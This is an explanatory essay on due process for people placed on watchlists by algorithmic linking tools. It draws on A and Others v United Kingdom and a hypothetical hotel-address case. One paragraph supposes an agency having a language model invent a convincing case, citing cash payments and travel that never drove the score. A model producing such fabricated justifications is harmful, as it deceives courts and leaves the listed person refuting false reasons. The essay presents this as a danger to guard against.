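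A security-cleared advocate can do little for someone who has not been given a reasonable summary of the case against them. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned men Britain had detained without charge as suspected terrorists, the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough to give his advocate effective instructions. It found the procedure fair to those who knew of specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places, but unfair to two men who knew about money they had allegedly raised but not about the evidence linking it to terrorism.

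Suppose an agency puts a man on a watchlist after a linking tool connects him with a smuggling ring. The tool matched an address he gave when booking a flight to one that appears in three reports about the smugglers, two of them from the same informant. The address is a 300-room hotel where he stayed for his cousin's wedding. The table shows what each remedy could do for him.

| Remedy | If the agency knows why the tool linked him | If the agency has only a score |
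|---|---|---|
| Summary | "You used an address linked to smuggling"; he can answer with the hotel bill and the wedding invitation | "Our system considers you a risk"; he can only deny it |
| Cleared advocate | She sees that the address is a hotel and that two reports share a source, but cannot ask why he stayed there | She sees a number and the records the tool searched, without knowing which ones mattered |
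| Closed hearing | The judge questions officials, has the address removed for a rerun, and can order them to delist him | The judge hears how often the tool is right in general, but nothing about this man |

Even in the middle column, each remedy can fail. If the informant is the only person who could have told the agency about the address, naming it might expose him. The summary might then mention only "associations of concern", and the man would not know that a hotel bill could help. The advocate could ask the court to order a fuller summary, but she can't explain that he was there for a wedding if she doesn't know about it. A judge who hears only from officials may not think to ask whether the address is a hotel.

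In the right-hand column, everyone could have full clearance and still be unable to examine the reason for the listing, so the agency could not summarise it either. The agency might be tempted to have a language model write a case against him from his records. The model could produce a convincing paragraph about cash payments and unusual travel, even though neither had influenced the score. He and his advocate would then spend the hearing refuting reasons that the agency had made up afterwards, and the hotel might never come up.

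Good records can help in some of these cases. If the agency kept the tool's version and input, the advocate can ask for reruns with one fact removed at a time, which may show that the link disappears without the address. This is slow, and it may fail if several facts act together or the score barely changes. The judge should therefore also ask what evidence would justify the listing if the tool had never run. If officials can point to intercepted messages in which the man arranges a delivery, she can test those. If they have only the score, they should take him off the list, because she has nothing to test.
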